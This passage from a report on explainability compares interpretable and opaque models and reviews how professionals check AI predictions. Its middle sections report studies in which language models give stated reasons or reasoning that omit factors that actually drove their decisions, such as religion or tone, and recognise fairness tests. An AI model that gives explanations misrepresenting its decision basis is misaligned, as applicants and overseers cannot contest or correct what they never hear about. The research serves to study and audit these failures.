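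A common measure of accuracy in lending is the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If error means the shortfall from 1, the EBM would have an AUC of about 0.79 where LightGBM had 0.80, and about 0.76 where Kumo-Tabular had 0.80.

The table shows tuned, ensembled versions of every model except Kumo-Tabular, which used its default settings. With default settings and no ensembles, the EBM (1,192) scored about the same as LightGBM (1,184) and XGBoost (1,209), but well below CatBoost (1,361). Much of the EBM's disadvantage therefore appears only when developers put considerable effort into tuning and combining the opaque models.

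The loss of accuracy also varies with the data. When Koike removed the pair terms from EBMs, the typical error on bicycle rentals rose from 49 to 100, probably because the time of day matters differently on workdays and weekends. On datasets about income and diabetes, removing them lowered the AUC by 0.002 at most. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used a pretrained model to find a few useful interactions and added them to an EBM. On small datasets with numerical outcomes, the EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost (2.26 against 3.30 among six models), though the pretrained model did better still (1.63). This is a promising use of an opaque model because the model helps design the EBM but takes no part in its decisions.

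Scorecards can lose more accuracy. Kanziga and colleagues' results imply an AUC of about 0.72 for the scorecard and 0.78 for XGBoost on Taiwanese credit card data, and about 0.85 and 0.87 on a survey of bank account ownership in four East African countries. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Pretrained models had the best average results, and their advantage was largest when there were few past cases or few defaults.

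The 2021 claim that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy is no longer true on fixed datasets. Rudin's more cautious claim, that the difference is often small, still holds for additive models compared with boosted trees, but it is much weaker for comparisons with the newest pretrained models. Benchmarks can't test Rudin's other point, that people who can read a model may improve the data.

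Since the loss of accuracy varies so much, a lender should measure it on its own data. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that use opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones would be. This seems more workable than Rudin's stricter proposal, a ban on opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well, because regulators wouldn't have to decide how small a difference counts as equal. It would also show applicants and regulators how much accuracy the lender gains by using an opaque model.

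Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps the scorecard, corrects it with XGBoost, and reports how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard. On the East African data, the combined model nearly matched XGBoost. But people with no more than primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than others to get a prediction that relied heavily on the correction. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because the same correction counts for more when the scorecard's probability is low. Even so, a lender using such a model would need to check whose decisions are harder to read.

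### When the formula isn't enough

Even a simple formula becomes unreadable if it is too long. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and some credit models have far more features than that. Many of those features are *engineered*, such as the average balance over 90 days divided by the credit limit, and each needs its own explanation.

Curves can be hard to read too. When Koike trained an EBM on data about the *Titanic*'s passengers, the curves for age and fare were so irregular that any trend was hard to see. Koike's alternative allows only smooth hills and valleys in its curves and, in the main tests, no more than 15 terms. On the income data, these limits lowered the AUC from 0.929 to 0.912.

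Overlapping features can make even a short formula hard to interpret. The lender that bought files from two credit bureaus could have an additive model that raises an applicant's score for a late payment in file A and lowers it for the same payment in file B. Anyone reading the formula would notice something odd, which is an advantage over an opaque model, but they couldn't tell from it which file to name in a refusal letter.

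A rule can also be clear but unjustified. Rudin's rule list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never committed an offence. It learned this from arrest records, which depend on where the police look as well as on who breaks the law. Because the rule is visible, a defendant's lawyer can at least object to it at once.

### Images, free text and language models

Scorecards and additive models work when each feature means something by itself. A list of points for the pixels in an X-ray would explain nothing, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. One identifies a sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, and the comparisons determine their answers.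 But a neural network still determines what counts as similar, and nobody can read that step as a formula.

Free text has the same problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A large language model that reads a loan application and recommends refusing it has no short list of features with points attached. A lender could instead have the model extract facts from the application, such as income and debts, and pass them to a scorecard. The scoring would be readable and the applicant could check the extracted facts, but the extraction would remain opaque.

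## Explaining decisions made with language models

Many job applications, complaints and case files consist mostly of text, which scorecards and tree ensembles can't use until someone turns it into features. A large language model can read the text directly. Its developers first train it to continue text, using a huge amount of writing, and then train it to follow instructions such as "assess this applicant". Organisations now use these models at several points in decisions about people.

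*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes two hiring products already on the market. Greenhouse's tool extracts skills and job histories from applications to match candidates with vacancies, and LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant assesses candidates against qualifications that a recruiter has approved. The recruiter may still make the decision, but the software influences which applications get attention. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports on a lawsuit claiming that Workday's personnel software screened out applicants at other companies. The dispute is about AI screening in general, whether or not it uses a language model.

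According to Priest's *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), companies increasingly use language models to sort and settle consumer complaints too. In a growing line of research on credit, language models have a smaller role. A conventional model scores the applicant, and a language model turns the SHAP values into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) explains that researchers add this step because neither loan officers nor applicants read lists of attributions.

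### What changes when a model reads text

The invented lender's formula uses only income, debts and late payments. A language model reading the same applicant's file could respond to anything in it, including a name, a spelling mistake or the tone of a covering letter. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave six open models résumés that presented the same qualifications in different wording and layouts. Results changed with the presentation, and a model's ability to pick out stronger candidates didn't guarantee stable results. A model might also infer something about a person, such as their age, without recording it anywhere. Colorado's draft rules would require an employer to disclose that inference, which would be hard to do without a record of it.

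A language model can also give different outputs for the same input. It writes a small piece of text at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely continuations. Developers can set it to always choose the most likely one, but models that run on a provider's servers may still give different answers.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, put 191 borderline résumés through the same screening three times. A résumé passed if the model's average score for it was at least 0.75. The verdict differed between runs for 2 of the 191 résumés with GPT-5.5 and for 5 with Claude Opus 4.7. But few of the résumés scored as high as 0.75. With a cut-off just below 0.6, which many more reached, the numbers rose to 15 and 14. An applicant's result may therefore be quite stable unless their score is close to the cut-off, where it may be partly a matter of luck.

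Priest tested the effect of wording on 1,000 real complaints about US financial companies. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different ages, regions, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about whether to pay money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, depending on the system. Some rewrites altered a fact, but the inconsistency persisted among those in which two independent models found no important change. Relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as style, so the systems weren't deciding at random. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's small gaps between education and class groups, but it didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

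Finally, a language model can explain its own decision, but the explanation is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what produced the decision. SHAP values can also mislead, but software calculates them by running the model that made the prediction.

### The model's stated reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation is to give the model the case and ask for a decision with reasons. This costs almost nothing and produces a few readable sentences. However, the reasons can misdescribe the case or cite a true fact that had little influence on the decision.

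A language model's explanation can misdescribe the text it judged. Such errors can be common, but they are easy to check for. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between encyclopedia entries and say what a rejected entry lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the entry. Larger models reading résumés may do better, but an employer should still search the résumé before telling an applicant that it doesn't mention a skill such as SQL.

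Testing whether a true reason affected the decision takes more work. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the US bank BNY gave eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts. For each client, the models had to choose one of 13 financial advisers and name the three facts that most influenced the choice. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to see whether the choice changed, and hid all but one fact to see whether it stayed the same. They ran each version three times.

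In about 58% of cases, by either test, the model left out at least one fact that had more influence than one it named. This is a harsh comparison, because it sets the strongest of 15 unnamed facts against the weakest of three named ones. But US lenders face a similar requirement, since a refusal notice must give the *principal* reasons. More reasoning before the answer reduced omissions. For GPT-5.4, the omission rate by the second test fell from 76% with reasoning turned off to 40% at the highest setting.

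There is also evidence in favour of stated reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including ones on income, staff turnover and bank marketing. Five other models saw an answer from the model under test and predicted its answer to a case that differed in one or two features, with and without its explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure is:

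gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 75% to 82%, for example, the gain would be 0.07 / 0.25 = 28% of the possible improvement. The 18 models tested had gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider couldn't guess. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

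These findings are compatible. Stated reasons are informative on average, so they help a developer look for patterns across thousands of cases. But a rejected applicant receives only one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that language models give unreliable answers when asked what would have changed their decisions. It tested the answers by submitting the changed case in a new session, where the model couldn't see its earlier decision. An organisation can run the same check before passing on any such answer as advice.

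### The model's visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A reviewer can read these steps to see which facts came up and how the model weighed them. The steps are more detailed than a short list of reasons written after the decision, but they are also generated text and can leave out something that mattered.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could justify answers without mentioning a detail that had biased them. Later tests often add a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examine cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another comparison in which reasoning models were substantially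 more faithful than others, though it used only one type of hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of judging a whole chain of thought by whether it contains certain words. But even if every written step is accurate, the omission is a problem for the person affected, because they can't dispute a factor they never hear about.

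Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions in tasks much closer to real decisions. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another model read 30 applications from each set and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, it wrote two versions of an application, such as one formal and one informal in tone, and the tested model decided on both. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted the decisions significantly in one direction but the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

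The flagged factors changed acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model refused one because of its debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, calling the same ratio an acceptable weakness. Someone who read only the refusal would have found its reasoning sensible.

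The test can err in both directions. The two versions may differ in more than the intended factor, a problem that led the researchers to discard 42% of the suggested factors. A factor also counts as mentioned even if the model dismisses it in its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan, but the background may still have affected the decision.

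The demographic effects may not carry over to newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed an effect after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2. They varied only names and turned off the models' reasoning where possible, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. The effects of tone and language ability, which the second study didn't test, are harder to spot because few people would think to check for them.

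### Attribution to words or passages

Attribution methods can also treat parts of a text as features. The software hides some words or passages, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. It then gives each part a number, often shown as highlighting. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025) finds that SHAP and LIME are the most common post-hoc methods in this field. Some researchers add heatmaps of *attention*, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. A large weight on a word doesn't prove that changing the word would change the decision.

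There is no natural way to divide a text into passages, and the choice affects how much each passage appears to contribute. Suppose a model invites a candidate to an interview in 80% of runs if the résumé mentions SQL anywhere, and in 30% if it doesn't. If the résumé mentions SQL twice, deleting either mention alone changes nothing, so deleting one passage at a time gives both a contribution of zero. Shapley values give each mention 25 of the 50 percentage points. As with overlapping features in a credit file, someone has to decide which passages belong together. Deleting passages may also leave a strange gap in the résumé that itself affects the result.

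The calculation also takes many requests to the model. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Juhasz and colleagues (2025) calculated SHAP values for three small open models on real loans, using 21 features instead of free text. Each model had to give a probability of repayment. With four random orders of the features, 22 steps per order and five reference cases, one explanation took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 requests, and explaining 250 loans took about 110,000. The models' own statements about whether a feature helped or hurt often disagreed with the SHAP values, though the models were asked about each feature in general and not about a particular borrower.

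### Changing one fact and running the case again

A more direct test is to change one fact, leave everything else the same and compare the decisions. Because the output can vary between runs, each version needs several. The effect of the changed fact is the difference between the two versions' rates of favourable decisions.

Suppose an employer's language model rejects a candidate and gives "not enough SQL experience" as the reason. The résumé also shows a 14-month gap between jobs. The employer runs four versions 20 times each:

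| Version of the résumé | Interviews offered in 20 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 6 | 30% |
| Unrelated sentence added | 7 | 35% |
| Sentence about SQL experience added | 8 | 40% |
| Dates changed to close the gap | 15 | 75% |

Adding SQL experience raises the rate by 10 points, but adding an irrelevant sentence raises it by 5. Closing the gap raises it by 45, so the gap seems to have mattered much more than the stated reason. The first row also matters to the candidate, because the unchanged résumé would have led to an interview in about three runs out of ten.

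Twenty runs give only rough estimates. The 95% interval for the effect of the gap is about 17 to 73 points, which is enough to show that it mattered. The interval for SQL is about −19 to 39, so a substantial effect is still possible. Narrowing that interval to 5 points on either side would take about 700 runs of each version.

Rastogi tested the effect of adding a fact that was listed as missing in a model's explanation of its choice. Because any edit can affect the output, he also tested adding an irrelevant sentence. The missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence in one set of tests, but not consistently in others. The clearest effect was that the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the entry criticised in the explanation than when he added it to another entry.

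The altered résumé must also make sense. Closing the gap by extending a job adds 14 months of experience, which might be what helped. Another version could keep the gap but explain it as parental leave, although that would add new information too. Testing each version in a separate session is usually better than showing them side by side. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under different names, the models always tied them, and when asked openly, they identified 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests. With applications of varying quality, candidates gained 0.11 places on average from being listed first.

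This method gives the strongest evidence of the four about an individual decision, but it tests only the facts that someone thinks to change. It also requires the same instructions, settings and model version, so an outside applicant can rarely use it, and even the employer can't use it once the provider has retired the model.

### Letting the model extract facts and a rule decide

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by limiting the language model to extracting facts for a scorecard or rule. For the invented lender, the model would record from the file whether income is low, whether debts are high and whether there is a late payment. The same three findings would always produce the same score, and the tone of the letter couldn't affect the formula directly.

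Researchers have built systems of this kind for other decisions. In *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), a language model checks whether suppliers' offers have certain properties, and coded rules decide whether each offer is valid. For some properties, the system also keeps the passage that supports the answer. Keeping the passage would be just as useful in a loan file, because a reviewer could go straight to the line recording the supposed late payment. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) presents a commercial product in which language models also turn official eligibility rules into code. In its developer's benchmark, the resulting program agreed completely with the formal rules. But a wrongly coded rule will produce the same mistake every time it is applied, so someone who knows the law still has to check the code.

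The model can also make mistakes when extracting answers from a file. An applicant whose only problem is high debts scores 60 and gets the loan. If the model misread a disputed payment as late, the applicant would score 52 and be refused. If the model had a 5% chance of getting each of the three answers wrong, and the errors were independent, about 14% of files would contain at least one error.

Roy and colleagues measured how well models fill in such a checklist. They made 210 versions of résumés for 14 jobs by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, and ran each version 20 times on four models. All four reliably noticed added qualifications, but detection of missing required ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These mistakes favour the candidate over others who have the qualification. The checklist at least makes the mistakes visible. When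 asked only for a yes or no, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted one software engineer in every run, even after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

The rule also needs facts rather than the model's opinions. Gao and Jiang tried a second procedure in which two copies of a model, one acting for the employer and one for the candidate, discussed each résumé and produced scores, which a fixed set of rules turned into a verdict. Verdicts still varied between runs for 28 of the 191 borderline résumés with GPT-5.5 and for 21 with Claude Opus 4.7, because the scores varied even though the rules were applied consistently. A question like "Is there a payment more than 30 days late?" suits this approach much better than "How reliable does this person seem?" An employer who wants to judge the quality of someone's writing or ideas may not be able to reduce the task to factual questions.

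A language model can explain a decision poorly even when the decision is correct and the rule is clear. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of fixed rules, including those for US food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home. The model truthfully cited the assets but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because it still owned the home.

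Arunkumar V's test is whether changing the facts named in the explanation could reverse the decision. This is possible only if the explanation names at least one changeable fact from every separate reason for refusal. The invented lender refuses anyone with at least two of three problems: low income, high debts and late payment. An applicant with all three therefore has three separate reasons for refusal, one for each pair. An explanation that names any two problems covers every pair, but one that names only high debts misses the pair of low income and late payment.

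When a refusal had several reasons, 23% of the weakest model's explanations passed, compared with 92% to 99% for the five leading commercial models. Reasoning before the answer helped, but in six of nine tests with reasoning or leading models, the share that passed fell below 80% when four or more independent reasons applied. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped every open model that had room to improve. Checking only whether the stated reasons were correct was almost useless for finding bad explanations, because most of those reasons were correct.

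A refusal letter based on SHAP values can also suggest a change that may not be enough to get the loan approved. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a case from a German credit dataset. The letter names the length of the loan as the main problem and suggests asking for one closer to 18 months. It reports the SHAP values accurately, but the lender would have to run the scoring model with an 18-month loan to find out whether the application would then be approved.

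*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reported that earlier systems combining language models with formal rules could check decisions, but none could verify that the notices agencies sent to people met the legal requirements. When a readable rule makes the decision, a simpler safeguard is to use the rule itself to calculate the reasons for the decision and the changes that would reverse it. The language model then only has to put these into plain words, and software can check that the letter includes every item. The invented lender has only three possible problems and eight possible applicants, so a fixed template would be enough, without a language model.

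## Whether professionals can check a prediction before acting on it

A loan officer who sees the applicant's 42 points, or a doctor who sees a warning of sepsis, can in principle catch a mistaken prediction before acting on it. Several laws rely on professionals to do this. US law exempts some medical software from device regulation if clinicians can check its recommendations themselves. But in experiments, professionals often follow wrong predictions, and explanations seldom help them notice the mistake.

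### The US exemption for clinical software

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016, a federal statute has excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
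2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

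FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes how a developer can meet the fourth condition. The software or its labelling should explain in plain language what the tool is for, what data it needs, and how the developer built and tested it. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and any missing or unexpected data. The guidance suggests showing how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example by matching their data to the criteria in a practice guideline, but it doesn't recommend feature attributions.

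The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software failed the third condition if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still takes that view, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For instance, a tool can now recommend one particular antibiotic. The doctor then has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with, so the fourth condition matters more.

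In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet that condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours therefore stays under device regulation, while a long-term risk estimate may fall outside it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical".

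The statutory test concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible. A developer has to supply the information and may sometimes need to test whether users can work with it, but doesn't normally have to show that doctors catch the software's mistakes. The FDA discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead someone to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA links this danger mainly to urgency and to how much the software automates, which doesn't establish what doctors do when they have both the time and the information.

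### Information about predictive tools in health records

Many predictions reach doctors through electronic health record software. In 2023 the US health department adopted a rule on predictive tools in federally certified products. These products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to HHS (2023). The rule was meant to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information so that they could judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

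Since January 2025, vendors have had to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. A final rule published in October 2026 ends the requirement on 28 December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the certification programme will also stop requiring vendors to manage the tools' risks.

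According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the government justified the change by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for anti-discrimination rules. Most of the public comments opposed the removal, some on the grounds that the cards' real readers are the hospital teams that choose and monitor software.

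The government is probably right about the doctor at the bedside, because a card describes the tool in general, and even a doctor who read all 31 facts couldn't tell from them that a particular prediction was wrong. The commenters have the better argument about everyone else, since a hospital that doesn't know which patients' data a tool was trained on can't warn its doctors where it is likely to fail. Hospitals will now have to negotiate for this information in their contracts. The FDA still recommends providing some of it in its guidance for software that relies on the exemption, but it doesn't review that software before hospitals use it.

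### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also relies on professional users, but as one safeguard among several. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Like the other main duties for high-risk systems, these start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

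At the invented lender, a loan officer would need to know what 42 points means and which applicants the model does badly on, and would need the power to approve the loan anyway. Even with such an officer in place, the EU still requires the developer to manage risks and achieve appropriate accuracy, so less depends on the officer noticing every mistake.

### What professionals do when the prediction is wrong

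Researchers can test directly whether professionals check predictions by deliberately including wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* made a similar comparison with clinicians diagnosing autism in children.

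| Task and group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Autism, all clinicians | 62.5% | 40.0% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They had the image in front of them and were trained to read it, which is about as good an opportunity to check as a professional gets. The experiment can't show how often such mistakes would happen in a hospital. A real product should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, but people who rarely see an error may also stop looking for one.

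Image-reading software is outside the FDA exemption, so these results don't measure how well doctors check exempt products. But they count against the general idea that trained people will use the evidence available to them. Other studies had similar results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to accept wrong suggestions on difficult cases.

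Results were more favourable in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where professors and junior doctors made 1,300 diagnoses from images, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had agreed with the doctor's correct answer in 33 of those 46 cases, so bad advice can't explain those changes. It had disagreed in the other 13. The published figures imply that the AI gave a wrong answer between 41 and 46 times when the doctor had started with the right one, so doctors gave up the right answer in nearly a third of these cases.

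Rejecting correct predictions also does harm. When the doctors in this study disagreed with the AI and rejected its answer, their final diagnosis was correct only 31.7% of the time. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images, which they had not been trained to do. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, but the model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it every time. A professional check is useful only if the professional can tell which predictions to reject, and rejecting more of them doesn't achieve this.

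Sometimes the professional also affects the model's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI assistance. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' own accuracy didn't improve (69.8% before the AI's advice and 69.2% after). Five patients are too few to say much about AI assistance in general. Still, an operator who takes a poor image is unlikely to find the resulting error by checking the prediction against that same image.

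### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Ideally, an explanation helps people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured both effects for advice from an AI system that combines different kinds of data. Plain-language explanations increased the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they successfully overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

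If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, these figures mean that explanations change overall accuracy by

4.7*p* − 2.3(1 − *p*) percentage points.

That is a gain of 4.0 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and a loss of 0.2 points with one that is right 30% of the time. The gain comes entirely from people following the AI more often, so an organisation might achieve the same gain by telling staff to trust a good model. The researchers draw a similar conclusion and warn against taking the improvement as a sign that participants could tell good advice from bad.

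Other experiments found that explanations did not improve accuracy. In the ultrasound study, adding explanations to the model's estimate made no significant difference on average, though some clinicians improved and others got worse. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation did not improve their accuracy, though their confidence grew over the course of the experiment.

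Reviews of medical studies seem to disagree about whether explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found improvement in 5 of 13, no effect in 6 and worse performance in 2. Much of the disagreement may come from what the studies compared. Most of those in the imaging review compared accuracy before and after. One of its main examples, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI assistance that included explanations, so it doesn't separate the value of the explanation from that of the prediction. The less favourable review is the better guide for someone deciding whether to add explanations to a tool that staff already use.

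An influential trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, tested AI predictions with and without explanations. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, 75.9% with a standard model, and 77.4% when heat maps also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy to 61.7%, or 63.9% with heat maps. The heat maps were meant to reveal the bias, but the difference of about two points was too small to distinguish from chance.

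### Hiring, public benefits and child protection

There is less evidence outside medicine, and some of it comes from people who don't do the job professionally. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the AI's recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to about 90% of the time. This was an online simulation, not a study of working recruiters, who might trust their own judgement more but also have more applications to get through.

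In a pilot programme in six states, private companies use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, should pay for certain treatments. *Nonalgorithmic* reports figures for Texas from records that a digital-rights group obtained through a lawsuit. The AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians left all the AI's approvals in place, they approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

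These reviewers clearly weren't just accepting the software's results. The figures don't establish whether all their reversals were right, or whether they would have caught a mistaken approval. But the way the work is organised may help explain why they differed from the radiologists. When the software returned a negative result, a reviewer examined the request separately to decide whether the treatment qualified. The radiologists saw the suggestion while they were forming their own opinion.

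Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also overruled mistaken software. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some incorrect scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect ones, even though overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information, including the allegations themselves. Because this was not a controlled experiment, other differences between the cases may partly explain the result.

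### Why a wrong prediction can look convincing

People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In the review of medical imaging, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence, a more consistent effect than either review found on accuracy. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which participants first chose the right answer and the AI then suggested a wrong one. Participants with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time when the explanation was text. Bar charts misled experienced participants most often, 59.0% of the time.

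Even a visibly bad explanation doesn't always raise suspicion. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging tutors' feedback with AI assistance, summarises earlier experiments in which an AI gave a right answer with a flawed explanation. Most participants tried to make sense of the explanation and didn't doubt the answer. Misleading images tended to be more persuasive than misleading text, and the two together were more persuasive still. People were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other. But in medicine, the review that found improvement in only 5 of 13 studies also cites two in which explanations of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust.

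A feature attribution can also look sensible when the prediction is wrong, because it can't reveal an error in the file. Suppose a stranger's late payment was mistakenly recorded in the file of an applicant with high debts, lowering the applicant's score from 60 points to 52. The officer would see −10 for the debts and −8 for the late payment, as a lender would expect. Similarly, a heat map can highlight the correct part of a lung when the prediction is wrong, because it shows which area the model used but not whether the model classified that area correctly.

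Checking also takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. An officer with 60 files to finish by the evening has a reason to accept a plausible explanation, particularly if only overriding the score requires a written justification. This may be a sensible use of time when the model is usually right, but someone else bears the consequences of the mistakes.

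### Designs that make checking easier

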